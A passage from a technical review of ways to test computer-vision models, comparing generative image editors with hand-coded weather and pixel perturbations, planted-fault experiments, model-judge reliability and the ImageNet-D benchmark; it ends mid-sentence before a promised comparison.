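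The libraries were fairly weak baselines. One judge rejected an albumentations image because its fog was a uniform white layer that hid nearby objects as much as distant ones. The optical fog formula corrects this fault by using the distance to each object. Ruck and colleagues mention earlier physics-based fog and rain but did not test them, so their result applies to two popular libraries, not to hand-coded weather in general.

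They conclude that such libraries are unsuitable for safety-critical evaluation where realism matters. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they did not check whether the more realistic images were better at exposing faults or predicting failures. They all work for Advai, which sells automated stress tests for computer vision and so has an interest in cheap ways to make and check test images. But the company has no obvious reason to favour generators. OECD's *Advai*, a catalogue entry on the company's toolkit, lists camera noise, lighting and rotation among the changes it applies.

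### How far to trust the judges

Of the three judges, Claude accepted 75.9% of the altered images, GPT-4o 72.2%, and Gemini only 43.8%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 and 0.45 for the pairs that included Gemini.

Kappa was even lower on real photographs, between 0.13 and 0.33, but this is less worrying than it looks because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two judges who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance, so their kappa can be low even when they usually give the same answer. The published figures imply that Claude and GPT-4o gave the same answer for about 91% of real photographs and 88% of altered images.

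The four editors kept the same order whichever judges Ruck and colleagues counted. The comparison with real photographs did not hold up as well:

| Images | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by Claude and GPT-4o, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| imgaug | 1.3% | 38.9% |
| Real photographs | 99.4% | 94.4% |

Claude and GPT-4o accepted Qwen's images more often than real photographs, even though Qwen's images also had to preserve the original scene. Ruck and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that the edits exaggerate the weather. Their rain prompt specified visible streaks and wet surfaces, while a real photograph labeled "rain" may show only drizzle. Tests made from such edits would contain too much heavy rain and too little light rain.

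Unlike the other two judges, Gemini rated real rain above Qwen's. It may have detected artefacts that the others missed, or it may have penalised changes to the scene more heavily, a check that did not apply to real photographs. The finding that Qwen's rain "matches" real rain at 93.3% depends on averaging scores from judges that disagree about which looks better.

Ruck and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured images from their own company, and the results show no favouritism. Gemini accepted 74.4% of the Gemini editor's images, against a three-judge average of 90.2%. They describe this as self-critical, but the results don't show that, because Gemini's acceptance rates were low for nearly everything and its rate for OpenAI's images was even further below the average (62.5% against 85.8%).

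The larger gap is that no people rated the images. Other studies suggest that model judges rank edited images reasonably well overall but are less reliable on visual quality. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark of image generation and editing, a Gemini model's overall ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's, slightly higher than the 0.68 between people. For visual flaws, the model's correlation with people was 0.59, below the 0.64 between people, and the model was more lenient than they were. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) compares human and model scores for 100 edits and reports correlations of 0.66 for following the instruction, 0.59 for preserving content and 0.43 for quality.

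Human rating may be too slow to repeat throughout development, as Ruck and colleagues argue, but a single check of this experiment was feasible. Three people rating each of the 960 altered images would have given 2,880 answers. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports 4,500 usable answers from 35 people, who rated generated driving scenes alongside real photographs and simulator images.

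### Distance from real photographs

Ruck and colleagues also used a measure that involves no judge. They used two trained networks to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises its content. CLIP produces 768 numbers, and DINOv3, a Meta network trained on images without captions, produces 1,024. They then measured how far each altered image's embedding was from those of real photographs of the intended condition.

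For an image with embedding $x$ and a condition $k$, such as night, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of the real night photographs. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together, so a difference counts for more if real night photographs rarely differ in that way. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance $d_0$ to all the bad-weather and night photographs pooled together:

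$$d_{\text{rel}}(x) = d_k(x) - d_0(x)$$

A lower score means that the image is closer to the intended condition, and the score can be negative.

In an invented example, an embedding has two numbers that vary independently. The first averages 0.2 in night photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.5 in the pooled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second averages 0.5 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An edited image at (0.4, 0.6) is 4 standard deviations from the night average on the first number and 1 on the second, so $d_k = \sqrt{16+1} \approx 4.12$. Its distance to the pool is $d_0 = \sqrt{0.25+1} \approx 1.12$, so its relative distance is $d_k - d_0 \approx 3.0$.

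The subtraction is meant to remove features that all the photographs share, such as roads and buildings. Ren, Fort and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) after comparing two collections of small photographs. Only about 120 dimensions separated the collections, and the rest added similar amounts to both distances, which hid the difference.

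Ren and colleagues subtract squared distances, so a shared feature can cancel completely. In the example, the second number adds 1 to both squared distances, and the subtraction removes it. Ruck and colleagues take square roots before subtracting, so the second number cancels only partly and lowers the relative distance from 3.5 to 3.0.

They also estimate a separate covariance matrix for each condition, from about 890 photographs on average. Because a DINOv3 embedding has 1,024 dimensions, a matrix estimated from so few images can't be inverted without adjustment. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the relative distance works less well in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. The order of the tools is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

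In CLIP's embedding space, the editors' average distances ranged from 46.5 to 99.9, compared with 201.5 for imgaug and 299.6 for albumentations. This supports the judges' view that the editors' images were more realistic than the libraries' images. But GPT-Image-1 had the smallest distance, 46.5, compared with 53.7 for Qwen, which the judges had preferred.

The night images account for this reversal. Qwen had the lowest distance of any tool for fog (14.5), rain (9.1) and snow (6.3), but its distance for night was 185.0, compared with 130.3 for GPT-Image-1. Without the night images, the average distances would be about 10 for Qwen and 19 for GPT-Image-1.

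Ruck and colleagues looked at the night images on which the two measures disagreed most. Some of Flux's nearly black scenes scored between 92 and 142, although all three judges had rejected them. Gemini and Qwen images with visible streets and believable headlights scored between 337 and 406, although all three judges had accepted them. Ruck and colleagues suspect the embeddings depend too heavily on overall colour and darkness, and consider the judges more reliable here. A similar problem affected rain. One albumentations image had no visible rain, but its blue tint gave it a score of −2.4, lower than the average for real rain (0.2).

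The night prompt may also have contributed. It specified an "evening/twilight atmosphere" in which objects stayed clearly visible, so the editors may have produced convincing pictures of dusk. The judges could rate such images as realistic even if the images differed greatly from real night photographs.

### False weather or a changed scene

When a judge rejected an image, it explained why. Three language models then sorted the explanations by whether the weather looked false, the scene had changed, or both. The counts below are approximate because they were converted from the published percentages. Each tool received about 480 judgements. A rejection for both reasons is counted in both of the last two columns.

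| Tool | Rejections | Weather looked false | Scene had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25 | 7 | 17 |
| Gemini | 47 | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 68 | 14 | 52 |
| Flux | 179 | 173 | 36 |
| imgaug | 353 | 350 | 6 |
| albumentations | 364 | 359 | 63 |

Ruck and colleagues describe a trade-off in which hand-coded rules produce images that look artificial but preserve the scene, while the best editors produce images that look real but sometimes alter it. Imgaug fits this description, with 97.5% of its rejections only for looking artificial. GPT-Image-1 and Qwen also fit, with 74.0% and 66.7% of their rejections only for changing the scene. But Gemini, the second-best editor, failed more often on realism. Albumentations drew more complaints about changed scenes than any editor, mostly because its snow effect washed out the picture.

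A washed-out car is still in the same place, so its original label is correct even if the car is hard to see. But in one of Qwen's fog images, a black car and a white van had disappeared. If the tester kept the original labels, a detector that correctly reported no vehicles there would appear to have missed two.

Scene changes were rare for Qwen, at about 3.5% of judgements, but they could still distort a failure count. If a detector really fails on 3% of the images, vanished vehicles could produce about as many false failures as true ones.

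Developers can train an editor to preserve more of the original scene. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, trained a video editor on real bad-weather driving footage and then rewarded it for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. The reward measures how much each object's outline overlaps before and after the edit. This training raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69, though some improvement was likely, since the reward uses the same measure.

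An image-editing model can easily preserve a scene by changing very little. Another model in the same study scored better than RealWeather on preserving structure (0.01 against 0.04, where lower is better) but much worse on realism (2.24 against 4.99, where higher is better). Testers therefore need to report both scores.

### Realism in a model's own features

An image that looks real to a judge can still produce different internal responses in the tested model than a real photograph would. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared such responses directly in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They wanted to fill gaps in test sets with too few images of some condition, such as night. Their generator learned to turn day into night from real photographs of both, without needing matched pairs.

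They measured *drift* and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Drift is the distance between two groups of images in a network's features, and FID is a similar measure that always uses the same standard network. Lower numbers mean a closer match to real photographs of the target condition. "Before" refers to the original daytime or clear-weather photographs and "after" to the generated versions.

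| Images | Target | Drift before | Drift after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | night | 0.290 | 0.104 | 299.7 | 168.3 |
| Driving | night | 0.514 | 0.122 | 172.7 | 67.9 |
| Driving | rain | 0.400 | 0.062 | 109.7 | 98.3 |
| Driving | snow | 0.246 | 0.036 | 111.2 | 100.4 |

The generated images were closer to the target in every case, but only the wildlife row is based on the features of a model under test. For driving at night, Hashemi and colleagues used a general image network instead of the tested detector. For rain and snow, they used a network trained to label weather, because the general network responded too similarly to all the weather images.

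This choice may have made the rain and snow results look better than they were. Drift fell by about 85% for both, while FID fell by only 10%. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that many of these edits did little more than darken the sky and the overall scene. The weather network may rely heavily on that darkening, in which case low drift is weak evidence that the images contain realistic rain.

A wildlife classifier trained only on day images had an F1 score of 0.711 on day images, 0.100 on generated night images and 0.073 on real night images. F1 accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A driving detector trained only on day images scored 0.526, 0.372 and 0.354 in the same three conditions on a standard detection measure. For these two models, the score on generated night images was a good estimate of the score on real ones.

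Similarity in features did not always predict this success. As a control, Hashemi and colleagues swapped the two generators, so that driving scenes took on the grey infrared look of a wildlife camera at night. Drift from real night driving rose to 0.949, worse than for the unaltered day photographs, but the detector's score of 0.366 was still close to its real night score. The wildlife classifier scored 0.282 on the swapped images, when the correct figure was 0.073. A poor match in features therefore predicted a misleading score for the wildlife classifier but not for the driving detector.

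The detector's score on the swapped images may also have been close to its score on real night photographs by coincidence, since infrared-style images and real darkness could make it miss different cars. Hashemi and colleagues did not try a hand-coded darkening effect, which might have come equally close. Their method also needs real night photographs to train the generator, and a tester who has enough of those could test on them instead.

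General editing models avoid this requirement, but Hashemi and colleagues found that hand-written prompts for such models were unreliable for making test images. They give no figures for this. If they are right, the high acceptance rates that Ruck and colleagues report for editors with written prompts may be weak evidence of whether a tested model will respond to the images as it would to real weather.

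### Whether a test image has to look real

Dunn and colleagues argue that a test image only has to be recognisable, as in their example of an unrealistic palace with clouds added. They also say that a classifier meant to match human vision should correctly classify unrealistic but recognisable images too.

The opposing case is that such faults may never matter in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite a study of traditional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken 5,000 years of normal use to appear. They argue that developers with limited time should look for failures that users are likely to meet. If $q(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ occurs in use, the failure rate that users experience is

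$$\sum_x q(x)\,[f(x) \neq O(x)],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. An image that no camera would record has a $q(x)$ of practically zero, so correcting the model on that image alone does nothing for users.

Zhao and colleagues consider realism necessary but not sufficient, because a realistic image may show something very rare, such as a dust storm in a city that never has them. Rarity matters because it determines how many errors a fault causes. If a camera system processes a million images a year, a fault that affects one image in 1,000 causes 1,000 errors a year, while a fault that affects one in ten million causes one error every ten years.

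Testing only on common images would be inefficient, because a good model gets most of them right. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose starting from common situations and using guided search to find natural-looking failures nearby. Their paper is a research plan with no experiments. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) develops a similar approach and uses image-quality formulas such as PSNR in place of human judgement. This could exclude some realistic tests, since a moderate change in brightness lowers PSNR sharply.

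The argument that failures on unrealistic images are too rare to matter is strongest when the failure depends on the unrealistic part of the image, because users will never meet the problem. But if the clouds alone make the classifier mistake the palace for a castle, the fault could be common even though that exact picture will never occur, because real palaces are often photographed under cloudy skies. A tester can check this by running the classifier on real photographs of palaces in cloudy weather.

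## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

The example of a palace that becomes a "castle" when clouds appear comes from an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues planted the fault themselves. They trained a network to tell the two buildings apart by the sky, then checked whether images from their learned generator revealed this. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so a tester who finds ten can't know what share of them that is. With a planted fault, the tester knows in advance at least one fault that the test should find.

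### How to plant a fault

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a model on images in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to some of the dog photographs in a CIFAR-10 training set, then pasted the same patch onto test photographs of ships. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the classifier recognised fewer of the patched ships and fewer of the dogs without a patch. This hand-coded edit exposed the fault, but the experimenters already knew which patch to paste because they had planted the fault themselves.

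An ordinary test set may not reveal a planted fault. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs that carried four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The network scored 99.2% on test images with the same mixture of cues and 0% on images with the worst combination of misleading cues.

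Planted faults are simpler than many natural ones. Dunn and colleagues chose features that people can name, so that they could recognise a detection. They also ran their search on EfficientNet-B4, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, without planting a fault. The search produced at least 200 failing images for every pair of classes, but the failures did not follow a simple rule about clouds or leaves. Success with planted faults is therefore weaker evidence of success with faults that nobody can easily describe.

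### Eight faults in ImageNet classifiers

For each of eight faults, Dunn and colleagues assembled several hundred ImageNet photographs by hand and deliberately mislabelled some of them. In the palace set, for example, they labelled every building under a clear sky "palace" and every building under a cloudy sky "castle". They required each trained model to do well on a small set of held-out images with the same bias and badly on another small set with the opposite bias.

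They then made 200 tests for each model, 100 in each direction, by altering activations inside the generator until the model's label changed from, say, "palace" to a confident "castle". The search had no information about the planted feature. In the table, a detection is a test in which the feature visibly changed in the way expected from the fault.

| Planted rule | Detected, first class to second | Detected, second class to first |
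|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange if leaves are present, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd if tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug if handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
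| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |

Dunn and colleagues themselves judged the detections by comparing each seed with its altered version. They knew which feature to look for and acknowledge that some judgements were subjective. A tester who did not know the fault would have to notice the pattern among the other changes in the pictures. Almost anyone would notice that 94 out of 100 mountains had lost their colour, but a new slope in nine out of 100 pens could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

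The percentages also lack a baseline from models without the fault. If real photographs of volcanoes tend to be greyer than photographs of the Alps, a search that turns an alp into a "volcano" may weaken the colours whichever classifier is being tested. Dunn and colleagues used the same pairs of classes with EfficientNet-B4, so they had suitable images for this comparison, but they do not report matching percentages for that model.

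The search may have worked even where the percentage is low. Dunn and colleagues suggest that some models had learned a different feature that appeared alongside the intended one. The held-out sets can't rule this out, since a model that relies on white ground would pass the same checks as one that relies on snow. In other cases, such as lemons with leaves, the generator probably couldn't produce the necessary change.

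### Would existing methods have found nothing?

Dunn and colleagues say the important result is that the detection rates are well above 0%, the rate they give for existing methods, rather than how close the rates come to 100%. They base the 0% figure on the argument that neither tiny pixel changes nor a fixed effect such as artificial fog could detect meaningful faults of this kind. They did not run any hand-coded method on the eight models.

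The argument holds for tiny pixel changes, because changes too small to see cannot replace snow with grass. It does not hold for all hand-coded perturbations, which include colour changes and rotations according to Dunn and colleagues' own survey of earlier work. Reducing colour saturation takes a few lines of code, and ImageNet-C already includes such an effect. Doing this to photographs of the Alps would change the feature that the planted fault depends on, so a model that had learned the rule should start to label them "volcano".

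A mirror flip could plausibly expose two more of the planted faults, because it moves a mug's handle from right to left and turns a downward slope into an upward one without changing what the object is. The learned generator was worst at revealing these two faults. If the model uses the handle, flipping should change the label of most mugs, which would be much clearer evidence than a visible change in 15% of generated images. If the labels hardly changed, the tester would learn that the model had picked up a different feature.

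The remaining faults are harder to expose with a fixed rule. To make a dog stick out its tongue or add leaves to a lemon, a program has to locate the dog's mouth or the edge of the fruit. Turning off a screen is easy once the program has located it. ImageNet-C's fog might expose the cloud fault, since it also covers the sky and a model that uses clouds to predict "castle" might respond to it.

The true score for hand-coded methods is therefore probably at least one fault out of eight and could well be three. The learned generator still has an advantage, because a hand-coded test requires someone to think of flipping a mug. The generator's search needed no such guess, although a person still had to recognise what it had changed.

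### Do hardened models pass the same tests?

Dunn and colleagues also tested whether their generated images and pixel-level attacks expose the same weakness. They used two ResNet-50 classifiers that other researchers had trained adversarially, meaning on images with worst-case pixel changes. If both kinds of test exposed the same weakness, this training should help equally against both.

The hardening was only partial. Under direct attack, one model was still correct on 35% of images when the attack limited the total change, and the other on 31% when it limited the change to each pixel. Dunn and colleagues gave these models tests that had already fooled either EfficientNet-B4 or an ordinary ResNet-50:

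| Tests made to fool | Hardened against | Correct on pixel tests | Correct on GAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | limited total change | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | limited change per pixel | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | limited total change | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | limited change per pixel | 32% | 22% |

The hardened models did better on the pixel tests every time. Dunn and colleagues required both kinds of test to cause a confident mistake, so the pixel tests did not include borderline errors. The results fit their conclusion that the two methods expose different faults, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because several controls are missing.

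They do not report how well the hardened models recognised the generated seeds before any alteration. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and generated images may be harder still. If a model recognised only half of the unaltered seeds, much of its low score on the GAN tests would not be caused by the edits.

No one checked the labels of these images either. If about 80% of them kept their label, as in the earlier human study, and all the correct answers were on those images, 27% becomes 34% (0.27 ÷ 0.80), still far below 56%. With the lower estimate of 58%, which also counts the seeds that people rejected, 27% becomes 47%. For the tests made to fool ResNet-50, the 58% estimate raises 25% to 43%, which is higher than the 36% on pixel tests. If the pixel tests kept all their labels, wrong labels alone could therefore account for the smaller gap, between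 25% and 36%.

The experiment should also have included an ordinary ResNet-50 evaluated on the tests made for EfficientNet-B4, because pixel attacks often fail on a model with a different design, even if it hasn't been hardened. The table suggests that this mattered, since the score on pixel tests was 20 points lower when the attacks had targeted another ResNet-50 than when they had targeted EfficientNet-B4. Scores on the GAN tests hardly differed between the two targets.

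The comparison covers only pixel-level attacks, so it does not show whether fog, blur or a change in brightness would expose the same faults as the GAN.

### Separating the fault from the edit

A more recent medical study, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), includes the baseline that the palace experiment lacks. Xing, Rasal and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and planted a link between effusion and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Such a link is plausible in real hospitals because very ill patients often cannot stand and are X-rayed lying down.

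Xing and colleagues planted the link at ten strengths and used a learned generator to redraw each X-ray from the other direction. The redrawing changed 11% of the classifier's predictions with no planted link and 47% with the strongest. Across the same ten models, performance on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 11% baseline reflects instability in the classifier and side effects of the generator. A flaw in the generator would affect all ten models, so it is unlikely to explain the steady rise.

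Alavi used a placebo for the same purpose. Some of the test images were photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. At first, an edit counted as evidence of a fault if it changed the model's confidence more than a slight blur or change in brightness did. The placebo was an edit of the same size that left the suspected feature unchanged, such as replacing one lake with another.

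Under the first rule, 14 of 64 placebos counted as faults. Alavi had tested the images on which the model was most or least confident, and almost any large edit moves that confidence back towards the middle. When an edit also had to beat a placebo, none of the 64 passed, while all 34 real edits from the first round still passed. Alavi chose this stricter rule after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test. The same problem would affect a comparison between a faint hand-coded blur and a generator that redraws half the picture, since the larger edit could appear to find more faults just by disturbing the model more.

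A program can also check that the intended feature changed. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start with a dictionary of 6,144 visual features. They change one feature at a time and redraw the picture with a learned decoder. A change counts only if the classifier's answer changes and a second measurement confirms that the feature moved in the intended direction. They then rank the features by how many of these changes counted.

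To check the ranking, Bender and colleagues planted a fault by filtering the training photographs so that jets of water separated fireboats from lifeboats. This test was fairly easy because they chose the photographs using one of the dictionary's own entries, which guaranteed that the dictionary contained the fault. A more demanding test used unfiltered data for a pair of railway classes. The method picked out graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a misleading cue for freight cars, and railway tracks, which they had not.

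### Exact edits and generated edits

Alavi could compare generated edits with a known correct result because the bird images were assembled from separate parts. A program can use a bird's stored outline to replace everything behind the bird, and it can add or remove a watermark exactly. These edits are hand-coded but still depend on the content of the picture. A fixed rule like this could also move a wolf from snow to grass if someone supplied the wolf's outline.

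In a trial on 200 images from each dataset, Alavi tried three ways of making such changes with diffusion models. The first used only InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions. The second pasted the original bird or car back into InstructPix2Pix's output. The third used Stable Diffusion to redraw only the area around the object. An edit counted as usable if a vision-language model accepted it, separate detectors confirmed the requested change, and the object remained intact.

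| Images | InstructPix2Pix | With the object pasted back | Redrawing around the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 8.0% | 29.0% | 27.5% |
| Birds without watermarks | 6.0% | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| Cars in town or country | 0.5% | 26.5% | 42.0% |
| Average | 4.8% | 28.3% | 38.8% |

InstructPix2Pix altered the object in at least 75% of the images in every dataset. The vision-language model missed many of these errors, and 81% of the car edits it accepted had changed the car. Pasting the object back or redrawing only the area around it almost eliminated changes to the object, but many of the requested changes still didn't happen. When the tool redrew the area around the birds without watermarks, the vision-language model reported the requested change in 92.5% of images. Among the edits it accepted, the detectors found the new background in only 53%. When the requested change is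 missing, a classifier that keeps its answer looks robust even though it wasn't tested on that change.

Success also depended on the feature. Redrawing around the object produced the intended background in 48% to 79% of images, but none of the three methods added or removed the watermark more than 9% of the time. A short program can add or remove it perfectly. These editors are based on models from 2022 and are much weaker than those Ruck and colleagues tested on driving scenes, so current editors would probably do better.

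Alavi then retrained classifiers on edited images to remove their faults. This tests how well the edits help repair faults rather than detect them, but both uses depend on edits that change the right feature. The figures below are accuracies on the hardest group of images, such as waterbirds on land.

| Images | Before retraining | After exact edits | After generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
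| Birds without watermarks | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Cars in town or country | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

The comparison favours exact edits because these datasets come with the outlines and replacement parts that the program needs. A collection of dog pictures had no outlines, so Alavi could use only generated edits, which raised accuracy on the hardest group from 55.1% to 73.2%. Generated edits did not help with celebrity portraits, where hair colour was the label and gender was the misleading cue.

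### Faults that conceal each other

A test that changes one feature at a time can miss a fault when the model relies on several misleading cues. Alavi explains this with a simplified linear model. Let $s_0$ be the strength of the genuine evidence and $s_j$ the strength of cue $j$. The model's margin in favour of the correct label is

$$M = s_0 + \sum_{\text{cues that agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{cues that mislead}} s_j,$$

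and the model is correct when $M$ is positive.

In an invented example, the genuine evidence has strength 1 and each of three cues has strength 2. When all the cues agree with the evidence, the margin is 7. Reversing one cue lowers the margin to 3, so the answer stays correct. Reversing two lowers it to −1 and causes a mistake. A tester who reverses one cue at a time and counts only mistakes will find nothing, despite the large drop in the margin.

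Real networks behaved similarly. When Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog images, counting changed predictions detected none of them in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's margin detected all eight. A low failure count can therefore hide heavy reliance on irrelevant features, whether the edits are hand-coded or learned.

Repairing one fault can also uncover another. After retraining removed the bird classifier's reliance on backgrounds, its accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had previously helped it classify some of those images correctly.

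### Designed experiments

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) borrows a method from agricultural and industrial research to test many features together. The tester lists factors such as lighting and camera angle, generates images in planned combinations and measures the model's error on each. For every factor, an analysis of variance then gives

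$$F = \frac{\text{variation between the groups' average errors}}{\text{variation within the groups}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the factor makes little difference to the average error. Testing every combination of five factors at two settings each takes $2^5 = 32$ images, but Sarkar describes a plan that needs only eight. Eight images are too few to fully separate the effect of one factor from the joint effects of others, which normally takes 16. Sarkar's audits used thousands of images for one task and hundreds for another, so they do not test whether the small plan works.

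In one experiment with simple drawings of three shapes, Sarkar planted a perfect link between shape and horizontal position and limited the training images to a narrow range of rotations. The analysis gave $F = 45.9$ for rotation but only 2.1 for horizontal position. Both were statistically significant, and Sarkar counts both faults as found. But size (5.8) and vertical position (1.5) were also significant, though Sarkar had planted no fault in either. A tester who didn't know which faults were planted would have had more reason to suspect size than horizontal position.

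The weak result for position probably comes from the method. Suppose the model calls everything on the left a square, everything in the middle an ellipse and everything on the right a heart. In a balanced test set, it is right about a third of the images in each position, so the error rate is 67% everywhere, even though the model uses only position. The fault appears only when the tester looks at shape and position together. Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis covers single factors and that combinations may need a larger design.

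In another experiment, a network was trained to outline objects in computer-drawn scenes. The 500 training scenes varied only in the objects' material, while five other factors stayed fixed. The analysis flagged four of the five: background complexity (the strongest, $F = 89.8$), light direction, light strength, and how much the objects overlapped. It did not flag camera angle, perhaps because the network performed well on new angles.

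After a repair, the $F$ value for background complexity fell to 9.8, but the value for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. The network's outlines were nearly perfect by then, with an overlap score of 0.998 out of 1. A large $F$ therefore doesn't mean that a factor causes many errors, since even tiny differences can produce one when everything else is almost constant.

Sarkar also planted a fault in one version of the image generator. Changing the drawing style in this version also changed the object's size, making rough shapes 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. The value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while the value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester with only this generator could have blamed the style for errors that the size had caused. Sarkar detected the problem by comparing the results with those from a generator that varied style and size independently. All of these generators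 were drawing programs with explicit settings. Sarkar did not try the method on diffusion models, for which a version with perfectly separate controls is rarely available.

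## Benchmark scores across many models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test images on which anyone can run any model, whereas experiments with planted faults usually test a few models trained for the purpose. Guided search makes new images for each model, so a model can look robust just because the search missed its failures. On a benchmark every model gets the same images, so researchers can rank dozens of models and check whether learned and hand-coded tests produce the same ranking.

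*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats this order as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark. Its scores don't have to equal the scores on real images, but a model that does better on real images should also do better on the synthetic ones. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1.

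### ImageNet-D

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of 113 kinds of object. Each prompt combined an object with one background, texture or material, such as a backpack in a wheat field or a leather backpack. The 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials gave 61,811 combinations.

The benchmark includes only pictures that four reference models, three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50, all misclassified. Graduate students checked these pictures, and paid workers then answered whether they could recognise the object and whether it could be used as that object. The workers' agreement on a sample was 91%. The benchmark has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background.

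Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models, and accuracy fell by between 14 and 60 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 72.1% | 12.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, chat models that accept images, had an easier task than the classifiers. They chose between the correct answer and the wrong class that a CLIP reference rated most likely. Guessing would score 50% on this task, and LLaVA did no better. The chat models' scores are therefore not comparable with the others.

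### How selection exaggerates the fall

Before the selection, one of the CLIP reference models classified 94% to 96% of the generated pictures correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. It scores zero on the final benchmark only because Zhang and colleagues removed every picture it got right.

Selecting the images that all the reference models misclassify also lowers the scores of models not used in the selection, because models tend to make some of the same mistakes. In an invented example, a new model correctly classifies 9,500 of 10,000 generated images, or 95%. The reference models all fail on 300 of the images, and the new model fails on 240 of those, so it scores 20% on the selected images. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of reference models from one to eight, the accuracy of new models kept falling, though more slowly after four.

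As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to real ImageNet photographs. CLIP (ViT-B/16) scored 11.1% on the selected photographs, LLaVA 41.4% and MiniGPT-4 65.2%, all lower than on ImageNet-D. They reasonably conclude that generated images are about as good as real ones at exposing failures that models share. However, CLIP's fall from 68% to 22% is not evidence that generated images are especially hard, since selection alone produced a larger fall on real photographs.

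Selection also concentrates labelling errors. If the generator draws the wrong object, all four reference models will probably "fail", so nearly every such image is selected. If 100 of the 10,000 images in the example had wrong labels, they could make up a third of the 300 selected. The human check on ImageNet-D was therefore essential.

Selection can also change the ranking of models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed the questions that were easy for a reference model and repeated the process with 18 different references. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on one test, but none scored above 45% on the questions that remained after filtering with the strongest reference. The ranking changed with the choice of reference, and models built on the same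 base as the reference did disproportionately badly. The remaining questions were also more likely to have labels that people disputed.

By this reasoning, ImageNet-D should be hardest for CLIP models and should favour models that make different mistakes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives some reason to expect a difference. It compared 89 models and found that most relied on misleading cues in the same classes, while CLIP models without ImageNet training differed most from the rest. Yet the CLIP models outside the reference group scored about 22% on ImageNet-D, while classifiers trained on ImageNet scored between 7% and 14%. Those classifiers may have already done worse on the generated pictures before selection, but Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy before selection for only one CLIP model, so the effect of selection on the ranking is unknown.

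### Opposite orders on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D

ImageNet-D does allow one direct comparison with a hand-coded benchmark. Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and four variants whose developers had used altered training images to make them more robust:

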